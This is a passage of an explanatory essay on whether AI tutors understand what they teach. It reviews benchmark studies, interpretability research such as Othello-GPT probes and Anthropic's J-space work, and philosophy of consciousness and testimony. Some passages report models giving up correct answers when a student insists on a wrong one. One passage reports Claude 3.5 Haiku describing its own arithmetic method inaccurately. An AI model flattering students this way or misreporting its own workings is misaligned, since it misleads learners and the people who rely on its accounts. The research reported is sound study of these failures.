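One of their two examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly. You divide the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and continue until nothing is left over. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the greatest common divisor is 3. The scale has five levels:

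| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Getting the right answer in a simple case | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 |
| 2 | Showing each step | Do the same for 462 and 948 |
| 3 | Giving instructions that work for any input | Write a program for the method |
| 4 | Finding a case with a given property, or explaining the method to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that takes the most steps when paired with 55 |
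| 5 | Reasoning about changes to the inputs or the method | Does doubling the larger number always add divisions? |

The answer to the level 5 question is no, because Euclid's method needs two divisions for 3 and 2 but only one for 6 and 2. To find such a case without trying numbers at random, you have to see how the number of divisions depends on the remainders. Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could manage the first three levels.

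They first tried the scale on students of algorithms and analysed the answers of 13 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students who said they understood the algorithm. Scores fell from each level to the next, and the doctoral students did better than the undergraduates at levels 4 and 5. This suggests that the scale measures depth of understanding, though the sample is small. They then gave 60 randomised versions of the survey to each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did about equally well, and both beat GPT-3.5 on every question. GPT-4 scored higher than the undergraduates at levels 3 to 5 and close to the doctoral students overall, but the doctoral students did better at level 5.

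Some of the models' mistakes were unlike the students'. GPT-3.5 claimed to have disproved a true statement about common divisors with a counterexample in which both sides of the equation equalled 2. GPT-4 and GPT-4o noticed when their counterexamples failed but kept offering new ones, sometimes until their replies turned into nonsense. The other algorithm in the study finds the greatest possible flow through a network, such as a system of pipes, by repeatedly sending more along a route with spare capacity. Reid and Vempala asked for a network in which the algorithm would repeat this step exactly six times. None of the models produced a network that worked. Of the nine students who were given the question, six drew six separate routes side by side and three left it blank.

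The models may have reproduced answers from their training data instead of reasoning. Reid and Vempala reply that they filled in the calculation questions with random numbers, so the models had almost certainly never seen those exact questions. But calculation belongs to the lowest levels, which a script could pass. One level 5 question is why consecutive Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) make Euclid's method take the most steps, which many textbooks explain. The evidence against memorisation is therefore strongest where the questions require the least understanding. Reid and Vempala fairly point out that the students had probably met these facts before too, but asking someone to repeat an explanation is a poor way to find out whether she understands it.

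The three models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones are much better at mathematics, so we can learn little about a current tutor from the older models' mistakes. We could still use the five levels to test one.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Examiners judge from a few answers whether a student understands a whole topic. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make that mistake in every haiku she writes, and an examiner can see it in her definition.

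Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each possible use of the concept as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. A set of questions is a *keystone* if any person whose *f* agrees with *f\** on those questions must agree with *f\** everywhere. Passing a keystone therefore proves that a person understands the concept, but it doesn't prove that a language model does if the model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would. When a model passes a keystone but still has the concept wrong, they call it *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great.

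In one study, researchers used definitions as keystones, meaning questions that a person would be expected to answer correctly only if they understood the concept. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce an example that met certain conditions, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, but then failed to make them rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the lines did not rhyme.

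The failure rate was 0.40 for both producing and editing examples. For judging examples it was 0.55, but on a scale where 1 means doing no better than guessing. Since a guess is right half the time, the models misjudged about 27 per cent of the examples.

In another test, models produced an example of a concept and later judged whether it fitted. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. Two models that write out intermediate reasoning did far better, with 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1. They did worse when they had to write new questions on a topic, answer them and grade the answers. On the same kind of scale, o3-mini's failure rate was 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.50. In one case from this test, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that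 they are third cousins, and then disagreed with that answer when grading it.

Mancoridis and colleagues do not report human scores on the same tasks. Instead, they give examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence. People also memorise definitions for exams and then cannot use them, so a gap between defining and applying is not unique to machines. Writing rhymes takes skill as well as an understanding of rhyme schemes, and a language model receives text in pieces that do not directly show how words sound. Still, it would be odd for a person who explained rhyme schemes so well to fail so often with easy examples.

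A student whose AI tutor defines free fall perfectly should therefore not assume that it can apply the definition. The tutor could define free fall as motion under gravity alone and still tell her that a ball thrown upwards is not in free fall until it starts to come down. If we ignore the air, the ball is in free fall as soon as it leaves the hand, because only gravity acts on it. The models in this study came out in 2024 and early 2025, so a current tutor might do better, but its definitions alone would not show that.

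### Solving problems and tutoring well

A tutor also has to use what it understands to help someone who is confused. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, compared models on seven tasks in school mathematics. Some tasks involve solving word problems, others involve finding and correcting students' mistakes, and the rest involve writing the next thing a tutor should say. A separate model, trained to prefer hints and guiding questions to giving away the answer, compared these replies with ones that human teachers had written. The results for six of the models include:

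| Model | Solves problems alone | Solves them after a student's wrong answer | Finds the student's first mistake | Reply preferred to a teacher's | The same, in longer dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 13% | 41% | 64% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 19% | 56% | 63% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 84% | 37% | 50% | 46% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 74% | 57% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 49% | 47% | 6% | 5% |
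| SocraticLM 7B | 73% | 23% | 39% | 39% | 28% |

Macina and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between solving problems and teaching. Their best evidence is SocraticLM, a version of Qwen2.5-Math trained further on tutoring. The extra training improved its replies a lot but made it worse at solving problems. The trade-off is not inevitable, however, since LearnLM, which Google developed for tutoring, solved the most problems and also did best in longer dialogues.

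The smallest Llama model's results show a weakness in the scoring. The model failed to find the student's first mistake in most cases, yet the scoring model rated its replies higher than the teachers' 64 per cent of the time. A question such as "Can you walk me through your second step?" has the form of good tutoring even if the mistake is in the fourth step. Macina and colleagues checked their scoring model on 482 pairs of replies, and it rated an expert teacher's reply higher than a novice's in 84 per cent of them. But an expert's question is usually about the right step, so this check does not show that the scoring model would detect a well-phrased question about the wrong step.

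The results after a student's wrong answer are better evidence about understanding. The larger Llama model solved 91 per cent of problems by itself but only 19 per cent when a student had proposed a wrong answer earlier in the conversation. The two tasks did not use exactly the same problems, but both drew on grade-school word problems, and the gap is large. A tutor like this might well abandon a correct explanation if the student insisted that the heavier cart must keep up with the lighter one, whereas someone who understood why the heavier cart lags would have a reason to stand by it.

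Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Final Answers*, tested five OpenAI models in whole tutoring sessions. The models were released between 2022 and 2024 and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. Adults posing as students asked each model for help with the same 30 college algebra problems, which produced 150 dialogues. Two reviewers rated 90 per cent of the dialogues as high-quality tutoring. The models reached the right final answer in 88.6 per cent, but the reviewers found that everything the model wrote was correct in only 56.6 per cent. In some dialogues the model got intermediate steps wrong but still reached the right answer, and in a few it rejected a student's correct answer.

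"High quality" was not a demanding standard. Reviewers gave each dialogue 1 to 4 points on each of five criteria: clarity, feedback, well-judged support, problem-solving strategies and encouragement. Any total above 10 counted as high quality, so a dialogue rated "fair" on four criteria and "good" on the fifth would have passed with 11 points out of 20. None of the criteria covered whether the mathematics was right, so a tutor who explained incorrect mathematics clearly and kindly could still have passed.

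The figure of 56.6 per cent may be less bad than it sounds, because a single error anywhere in a dialogue counted against the whole dialogue. If a tutor sends ten messages, each with an independent 94.5 per cent chance of being correct, the whole dialogue will be correct about 57 per cent of the time (0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). A human teacher who made one slip in every eighteen remarks could still understand algebra. It matters more for understanding whether the tutor can recognise and explain the slip when the student asks about it, and the percentages do not measure that. The percentages are also rough for individual models. One reviewer judged 22 of o1-preview's 30 dialogues entirely correct, and the other only 15.

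Later research suggests that models have become better tutors, though not in every respect. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compared how expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models replied to the same student mistakes. The larger models came close to the experts in average quality. Replies tended to be rated higher when they restated the student's idea or pressed the student for accuracy and reasoning, and lower when they were very polite. In *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), Shi, Ren and colleagues used multi-turn dialogues on mathematics up to the eighth grade and found that leading models excelled at tasks with checkable solutions but struggled to apply teaching principles, such as giving a suitable challenge or useful feedback.

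Conversation length may explain some of this difference, since Macina and colleagues also found that most models did worse in longer dialogues. Both results are consistent with a model understanding mathematics but teaching it poorly, like the physicist who understands air resistance very well but lectures on it for twenty minutes.

### Evidence from inside the models

All these tests judge a model by what it writes. Block's lookup table would pass any of them that lasted an hour or less, and it would seem to have every ability on Hills's list. Hills could reply that the table has no control over the relation between *p* and *q*, because it only retrieves sentences that its programmers stored. This is a good reply, but it makes understanding depend partly on how a system produces its answers, and a language model might produce its answers using only narrow shortcuts.

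Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use research on the inner workings of neural networks to argue that models do more than this. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds of it. A model has *conceptual understanding* if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. It has *state-of-the-world understanding* if it also represents how things are actually related and tracks changes. *Principled understanding* requires it to find a rule that unifies many facts.

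Their main example of conceptual understanding is the Golden Gate Bridge. At each stage of its computation, a network turns the text into long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers often find that a direction in this space, called a *feature*, corresponds to something in the text. In 2024, a team at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the bridge in different languages, descriptions that did not name it, and pictures of it. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. The team then fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum. When a user asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, as well as responding to the bridge.

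Beckmann and Queloz use Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs, to illustrate state-of-the-world understanding. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had removed from its training data. One move can flip several discs, so a disc may no longer belong to the player who placed it. The model therefore could not simply read the position off the list of moves.

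To find out whether the network represented the board, researchers trained *probes*, which are small programs that try to read a fact from a network's internal numbers. A linear probe computes the score

w · x + b

where x is the list of numbers inside the network, w is a list of weights that the probe has learned, and b is a constant. A positive score means yes, and a negative score means no. If x is (3, 1), w is (1, −2) and b is −0.5, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the answer is yes. Such a simple probe can succeed only if the network already keeps the information in a fairly simple form.

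Li's team could not reliably detect black and white discs with linear probes, although more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to detect "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, and could read the whole board almost perfectly. Both teams also changed the model's representation of the board, for example by flipping a disc. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, which showed that it was using the representation to choose its moves.

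Principled understanding may develop in *grokking*, when a network that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples suddenly starts to solve new ones. By some measures, the network also becomes simpler inside as this happens. Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. They found that it represented numbers as rotations around a circle and combined the rotations. This one method gave correct answers for pairs of numbers the network had never seen, as a principle should.

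Othello has 64 squares and no hidden information, so it is much simpler than most subjects a tutor teaches. Even there, the model seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves, perhaps because cruder rules were enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that shortcuts and more sophisticated mechanisms coexist in the same network. On their view, we should ask which mechanism handles a particular task rather than give a single verdict on whether language models understand.

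A researcher could test the physics tutor by looking for where the model represents each object's mass and changing the value there. If the model uses the explanation from Newton's mechanics, its answer should change for the two carts but stay the same for balls falling in a vacuum. This result would be good evidence that the network contains something like Grimm's mobile map. The results for Othello and clock arithmetic show that networks can learn such structures, but not that any particular tutor has learned one for falling bodies.

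### What else understanding might require

A sceptic can accept all this evidence and still deny that the model understands anything. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with climate models. A scientist can find jet streams in the output of a climate model that has no variable for them, but nobody would say the model understands jet streams. Perhaps the board in Othello-GPT is likewise only a pattern that an informed observer can pick out.

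Beckmann and Queloz answer that linear probes can read the board, so the network stores it in a simple, usable form. They add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie next to each other, like the squares themselves. They make this second point cautiously, because Li's team found a weaker version of the pattern even in randomly transformed data, and nobody has shown that the model uses the pattern. Their best argument is that changing the stored board changes the model's moves. But shifting the winds that make up a simulated jet stream would also change the simulated weather. A sceptic can therefore accept that the stored board has effects and still insist that understanding takes something more.

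A sceptic may object that a network's internal states are not concepts, because concepts can be applied correctly or incorrectly, while a number in a network is only high or low. Beckmann and Queloz cite a reply by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who argue that training gives internal states a function by keeping the ones that help the network predict correctly. On this view, a state whose function is to represent a bridge is in error when it makes the model describe itself as a bridge.

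The sceptic might instead compare the model's internal board to a street map of Manhattan. A person can use the map to understand how the streets are laid out, but the map understands nothing. In the philosopher John Greco's terms, the map is a vehicle of understanding and the streets are its object. Othello-GPT has a vehicle but seems to have no reader. However, it updates its board after every move and uses it to find a legal next move, whereas a paper map cannot redraw itself when a street closes or choose a route. If doing these things is enough to be a reader, the network contains one, and a sceptic who thinks a reader has to be something else still has to say what.

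Another possible requirement is that a system must not get its grasp of a subject by luck, though philosophers disagree about this. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines someone who reads a history book full of errors and happens to misread every error as a truth. He thinks this person could understand the history, while Pritchard thinks people must acquire their grasp in the right way. Language models may meet even Pritchard's requirement, at least when they learn from accurate sources, since it is no accident that training on true descriptions of falling bodies favours an accurate model of how bodies fall.

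Consistency is a more promising requirement because researchers can measure it. A tutor that explains free fall correctly and then misjudges a ball on its way up lacks something that a good physics student has. But consistency comes in degrees, and people lack it too. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a bicycle or a helicopter works when they don't. Requiring consistency would count against the less reliable models and many people, but it would give no reason to exclude every possible machine.

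Someone who claims that no machine can understand a subject needs a requirement that people meet and no program could, however well it explained the subject and handled new cases. The obvious one is conscious awareness of meaning. Examiners do not check for anything like that when they decide whether a student understands mechanics. The sceptic can reply that they don't need to, because every human student has it.

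## Awareness of meaning, and whether understanding needs it

Some philosophers think that nobody could understand falling bodies without consciously grasping what words mean, while others think this experience only accompanies understanding. Distinguishing the two senses of "conscious" makes their dispute easier to follow.

### Experience and access

In 1995, Ned Block distinguished *phenomenal consciousness* from *access consciousness*. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with a toothache or the taste of coffee. Access consciousness is the availability of information within a system for reasoning, report and the control of action. In a later essay, Block writes that thought, reasoning, memory and decision can all occur without experience.

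Experience and access usually occur together. Someone with a toothache feels it and can also mention it or call a dentist. Block imagined a case of access without experience, based on a real condition called blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in one area, but they do better than chance when asked to guess where an object is in that area. Block's imaginary patient has learned to guess without prompting. The thought that there is a cross on his left comes to him, and he can reason with it and act on it, although he has no visual experience of a cross. Because the case is invented, it shows at most that access without experience is conceivable.

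Awareness of meaning is phenomenal, that is, it involves experience. If the tutor detects that the student's two claims about the tied balls conflict and uses this to choose its next message, it has access to the conflict, but it may or may not experience anything.

### The meaning-blind speaker

In part II, section xi of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein discusses a drawing that can look like a duck or like a rabbit. He imagines people who never experience the change from one to the other, then asks what someone would be missing if they did not experience the meaning of a word. Such a person would not know what to do if asked to say "till" and mean it as a verb, and would not feel a word turn into mere sound after repeating it ten times, as most of us do. Wittgenstein calls this person "meaning-blind" in other manuscripts.

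The meaning-blind person can talk perfectly well. He can use "till" both for working a field and for a cash drawer, and can correct someone who confuses the two words. Wittgenstein thought that the meaning of a word generally lies in its use, and *The Philosophical Relevance of Wittgenstein's Discussion of Experiences of Meaning* notes that he already distinguished this from the experience of meaning in 1932. The meaning-blind person lacks something more like a musical ear. *What does 'Experiencing Meaning' Mean?* gives the example of a listener who hears none of the melodies in the slow movement of Gershwin's piano concerto as plaintive. To most of us, a familiar word seems to have absorbed its meaning, as if it had a face. Wittgenstein thought there could be people who lacked this feeling, and that they would have no attachment to their words.

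Commentators disagree about whether he thought the condition could really occur. If it could, a speaker might use words correctly and follow what others say without experiencing their meaning. In that case, fluent conversation would not prove that a machine is aware of meaning, but a machine without that awareness might still understand what is said.

The comparison has limits. A meaning-blind physics teacher has still watched balls fall and felt their weight, while a language model may have no experiences at all. Wittgenstein also thought that our feeling for words shows in how we choose and value them, so the teacher might write flat prose or miss puns. Looking for these signs is not a useful test for a language model, which can pick an apt word and explain the choice because it has learned from people who cared about words.

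### Understanding as an experience

The philosopher Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality*, describes a machine with a round hole and a square hole that sorts shapes into two boxes. A person can sort the shapes too, but we call only the person's ability mental. Strawson thinks this is because the person has experiences. He defines a mental being as one that has them or could have them in its present state, so a machine without experience has no mental properties. He says he is expounding an intuition, not offering an argument, so someone who doesn't share the intuition can reject the definition.

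Earlier in the book, Strawson gives an example that better supports his view. Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listen to a news broadcast in French. The same sounds reach both men, but Jacques hears a report about something while Jack hears a stream of noise. Strawson thinks the difference between them lies at least partly in their experience.

Strawson is surely right that Jacques has an experience that Jack lacks. But Jacques can also repeat the news in his own words and answer questions about it, so the example does not show whether the experience or these abilities make him the one who understands. Suppose a third listener feels that she follows every word but cannot answer any questions about the news. We would say she only seems to understand. A fourth listener answers every question correctly, including ones about what the news implies, but experiences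 the broadcast as Jack does. Strawson would deny that this fourth listener understands French, while someone who identifies understanding with an ability would say she does.

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, offers arguments that don't depend on that choice. He starts from the difference between believing something and grasping it. In his example, Jane has smoked for fifteen years and knows all the risks, but she quits only when a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer. Bourget says that her beliefs about smoking haven't changed, but she now grasps what she already believed. On his *phenomenal theory*, to grasp a proposition at a given moment is to have an experience with that proposition as its content. The rival *inferential theory* explains grasping by the inferences that connect a thought with other thoughts and intentions.

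Bourget's main objection to the inferential theory is that people can draw many inferences from something they do not grasp. He knows that the Sun's volume is 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, and can infer that the Sun is larger than his house and would make a bad tennis ball. Yet he says that nothing running through his mind would change if the numeral stood for ten times as much. Imagining a basketball next to an apple seed, which differ in volume about as much as the Sun and the Earth do, helps one grasp the Sun's size.

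He also argues that the inferential theory cannot measure how well someone grasps a proposition. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, and a brain can draw only finitely many. If a person can draw *k* of the first *n* consequences, her share is *k/n*. Since *k* cannot exceed some fixed number, the share approaches zero as *n* grows, which would mean that nobody grasps anything. If we instead count the consequences a perfect reasoner could infer, every person would grasp every proposition.

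A defender of the inferential theory can fairly reply to this second argument that physics examiners choose questions that matter to the subject instead of trying to count consequences. They might ask, for example, what happens to two carts of different mass under the same force. Choosing such questions takes judgement, which makes the theory vague but doesn't make it false.

The argument about the Sun's volume is better, but it shows less about understanding a subject than it seems to. An astronomer understands the Sun very well, even though she can't picture 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres any more clearly than anyone else. Bourget also says most people cannot fully grasp a four-dimensional cube, although mathematicians prove theorems about such figures. He thinks that with large numbers we mostly use symbols and rules that let us "emulate thinkers that grasp these facts". If this is enough for an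 astronomer to understand the Sun, then failing to grasp something in Bourget's sense is no reason to deny that a tutor understands mechanics.

Another of Bourget's cases, closer to the physics lesson, is a person who has checked every step of a proof and accepts the conclusion, but doesn't see how it follows until she has gone through the steps many times. Bourget says that her ability to draw inferences changes little when she does. This is doubtful, because a person who finally sees how a proof works can often rebuild it from memory or tell what would go wrong if she left out a step.

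In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney accepts Bourget's arguments and describes grasping as a match between what a person experiences and what she thinks. A student who thinks that two balls will land at the same time and then watches them do so might grasp the fact in this sense. An AI tutor without experience could explain why this happens but could not grasp it in the same way.

Searle makes the weaker demand that a mental state be able to become conscious. He argues that we always think of a thing in some particular way. A person can want water without wanting H₂O if she doesn't know that they are the same. Searle holds that her behaviour and neurons, described from outside, don't determine which way she is thinking of it, and that only how the water could appear to her in conscious thought does. On this view, a physicist in dreamless sleep still has beliefs about falling bodies, but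 a program that could never be conscious has none. A critic can reply that behaviour and access do distinguish the two ways of thinking, since the person who wants water asks for it when she is thirsty but looks puzzled if someone offers her H₂O.

### Understanding as an ability

Wittgenstein discusses a man who watches someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and says, "Now I can go on." The formula *n² + n − 1* may have occurred to him, or he may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Perhaps he just thought "that's easy" and wrote 41. Wittgenstein argues that none of these events is the understanding, because the formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. If the man goes on to write 40, we might conclude that he only thought he understood. Wittgenstein compares "understand" with "can", and philosophers such as Hills take a similar approach to understanding a subject.

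In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the related view that a person acts intelligently only if she first thinks intelligently about what to do. She can also do that thinking well or badly, so it would need an earlier act of intelligent thinking, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that a teacher's intelligence lies in how she asks and answers questions, not in a separate inner performance beforehand. This is a good argument against the view that a silent act of understanding must come before each sentence. It doesn't refute Strawson or Bourget, because they can say that the experience is part of understanding without claiming that it comes first and guides the speaker.

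The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for what Darwin and Turing had each discovered. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of one, and a computer adds correctly without knowing what a number is. People now use the phrase to say that language models perform well but understand nothing. Dennett's view only partly supports this, because he thought that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many competences working together. By this standard, a program that can only ask about the tied balls has one competence and almost no comprehension, while a tutor that also explains the answer, responds to Simplicio's objection and handles the carts correctly has more of both.

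### Skilled people whose minds are elsewhere

Understanding does not require a vivid experience of meaning with every sentence. A physics teacher giving the lesson about the tied balls for the twentieth time may be thinking about lunch. She still asks the question at the right moment and answers the usual objections, and nobody would say she has stopped understanding mechanics. Wittgenstein made a similar point in another manuscript, where he compared the experience of meaning to a dream and remarked that our talk is ordinarily dreamless.

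Bourget accepts something like this. He describes a philosopher who says the mental "supervenes" on the physical. When someone asks what she means, she has to pause before replying that two objects with the same physical properties must have the same mental properties. Bourget thinks she grasps her claim better after the pause than when she made it. He can still say she grasped it all along, in the sense that she was disposed to bring it to mind when she needed to. Strawson also allows that our ability to interpret speech seems to rest on processes that involve no experience.

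Defending their view this way would make the requirement much weaker. Understanding would then require only the capacity to have an experience, not having one while speaking. The distracted teacher has that capacity, but so does anyone who could think through the lesson when asked, and it is unclear why the experience matters more than the ability to do so.

An inattentive parent can read a bedtime story aloud, pronouncing every word correctly and even doing the voices, but when his daughter asks why the fox ran away, he has no idea. He knows the language but doesn't take in the story, apparently because he isn't conscious of what it says. The example shows that taking in something new requires access to it, since he can't report what happened, reason about it or answer a simple question. It leaves open whether experience is also required, as the other side holds, because he lacks both access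 to the story and an experience of it.

### A workspace inside language models

Researchers can look for access inside a language model, and many start from *global workspace theory*. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work separately and mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, from which other processes can read it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic looked for something similar in the company's models.

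Their method finds internal states that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it. In effect, they change a number inside the network very slightly and measure how much the scores for each word change, both immediately and later in the text. The ratio of the two changes is a slope. If the slope for "spider" is 3 in one text and 1 in another, the average is 2. For whole lists of numbers, the average slope is a table

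J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

where h is the list at one layer of the network and h_final is the list at the end. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand texts, so that the result would reflect what a state generally disposes the model to say. They call the set of states they found the *J-space*. It typically holds about 25 active word-like items at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity.

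These states affect how the model reasons. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. "Spider" was active in the J-space, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, replacing the word in this way produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

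In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The effect depended on the task:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
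| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The model therefore relied on the J-space to identify the text's language as Spanish or reason about it, but it could write good Spanish without using the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues compare blindsight to a similar result, in which a model can break lines of text at the right width with no character count in its J-space, although the count appears there when someone asks for it.

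They also suppressed the most active J-space items at each point in a text. The model could still write fluently, classify text and recall simple facts, and in Anthropic's summary, Claude "still interacted normally". But with the strongest suppression, it could answer almost none of the questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step. Fluent conversation is therefore poor evidence even of access. A good answer to Simplicio is better evidence because it connects several facts. However, a model that writes out its steps depends less on the J-space to hold them.

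None of this shows whether the model experiences anything. Gurnee and colleagues define access by what information does in the system, and take no position on experience. Drawing a conclusion about experience from their results requires a theory of how access and experience are related, and there are competing theories. If entering a workspace is enough for consciousness, the results support the view that the model is conscious. According to *recurrent processing theory*, consciousness requires later stages of processing to feed back to earlier ones. A language model computes each piece of text in one direction through its layers, which is evidence against its being conscious. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number of processing steps might matter more than feedback, but they did not test this. If consciousness depends on living tissue, the experiments are irrelevant. *J-Space*, an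 article that reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### What models say about themselves

If the tutor is asked whether it understands, its answer is weak evidence either way. A language model is trained on a vast amount of text in which people say "I see", "I finally get it" and "I understand how you feel". It could produce such sentences because they fit the conversation, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to them. Post-training then shapes how the model describes itself. If developers reward modest answers, the model will be trained to reply that it is only a program and understands nothing.

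Researchers have therefore tested whether models can report internal states that the researchers control. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20 per cent of trials. Gurnee and colleagues injected J-space items instead, and the model named the right one in most trials. However, they had already written the start of its answer, which said that it had detected a thought. When they injected nothing, its most likely answer was "elephant". Their test shows that the model can name an injected item, but not that it would have noticed one by itself.

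These results show that some of the model's reports depend on the states they describe, which imitating human talk would not require. But those states are information the model can access, and naming "lightning" correctly does not show that the model experiences a thought of lightning.

Models can also be wrong about how they reach an answer. In another 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When they asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The answer, 95, was right, but the explanation came from what people write about arithmetic.

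Talk about experience is similarly hard to interpret. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space, models asked for their stream of consciousness used far less language about feelings and sensations. The same happened when the models described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The model is not that person, so it can evidently produce rich descriptions of an experience it is not having. But novelists do this too, and they have experiences of their own, so the result doesn't show that the model has none.

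A student can easily check an AI tutor's claim to understand free fall by asking whether a ball is in free fall on its way up, and then whether a parachutist is. No similar question would let her check the tutor's claim that it is, or isn't, aware of what its words mean.

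## Whether a teacher must understand what is taught

A student who has learned about falling bodies from an AI tutor might conclude, without testing it, that the tutor understands them. Her inference assumes that no one can successfully teach what they don't understand. Whether that is true depends partly on whether she has only learned facts or has also come to understand why they are true, which is harder.

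### Teachers who do not believe the lesson

The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey invented a fourth-grade teacher called Stella, who believes in creationism and rejects evolution. Stella admits that the evidence is against her and that her belief rests on faith. She also thinks teachers should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she reads reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. Lackey says they now know this, although Stella does not, since knowing something requires believing it.

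Lackey argued against the view that a speaker can pass on knowledge only if she has it herself. Defenders of that view can reply that the biologists behind Stella's books had the knowledge, and that she only passed it on. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, answer with a longer example. Three physicists each hold a religious belief that the existence of a certain particle would disprove. One of them observes the particle and sends the result to *Nature*. The other two repeat the experiment and approve the paper, and Stella teaches the result in a high-school physics class. None of the four believes that the particle exists. If the students now know that it does, they know it because of sound experiments and honest reporting, even though nobody before them in the chain knew it.

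The philosopher Robert Audi objects that a teacher like Stella might teach whatever the school required, true or false, so her pupils would be right only by luck. This objection doesn't fit Lackey's Stella very well, because she chooses her material based on the evidence, but it fits some AI tutors better. A tutor that simply passes on its course notes will pass on any errors in them, so a student can safely learn facts from it only if someone has checked the notes.

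These stories do not show that someone can teach what they don't understand. Stella lacks belief, but she has studied the theory and could presumably answer a child's question about fossils. Carter and Nickel also describe a speaker who understands nothing of what he says. Ian, who is eight, phones the internet provider because his father has laryngitis and can't get his laptop online. Ian repeats the instructions without understanding them, and his father fixes the connection. His father learns what to do, but the adviser on the phone supplies the understanding. Carter and Nickel compare Ian to a voice message machine. If his father asked about a red light on the router, Ian could only ask the adviser.

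Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, adapts Lackey's story to ask about understanding. Lilith, a science teacher, denies that humans are warming the planet. When her principal asks for a seminar on climate change, she studies the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and teaches the theory without mentioning her own view. She knows how its claims depend on one another, can draw conclusions from it, and can use it to explain rising seas or predict what will happen to a glacier. Malfatti concludes that Lilith understands the theory but not climate change itself, because she rejects the best account of it. Her students trust her and believe the theory, so they come to understand climate change although she does not.

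Malfatti also imagines that Lilith is the first person to explain a plague of rats in southern India. Lilith reasons that, if the theory is right, heat and drought have killed off the cats that used to eat the rats. She tells her students, who believe her and become the first people to understand the plague.

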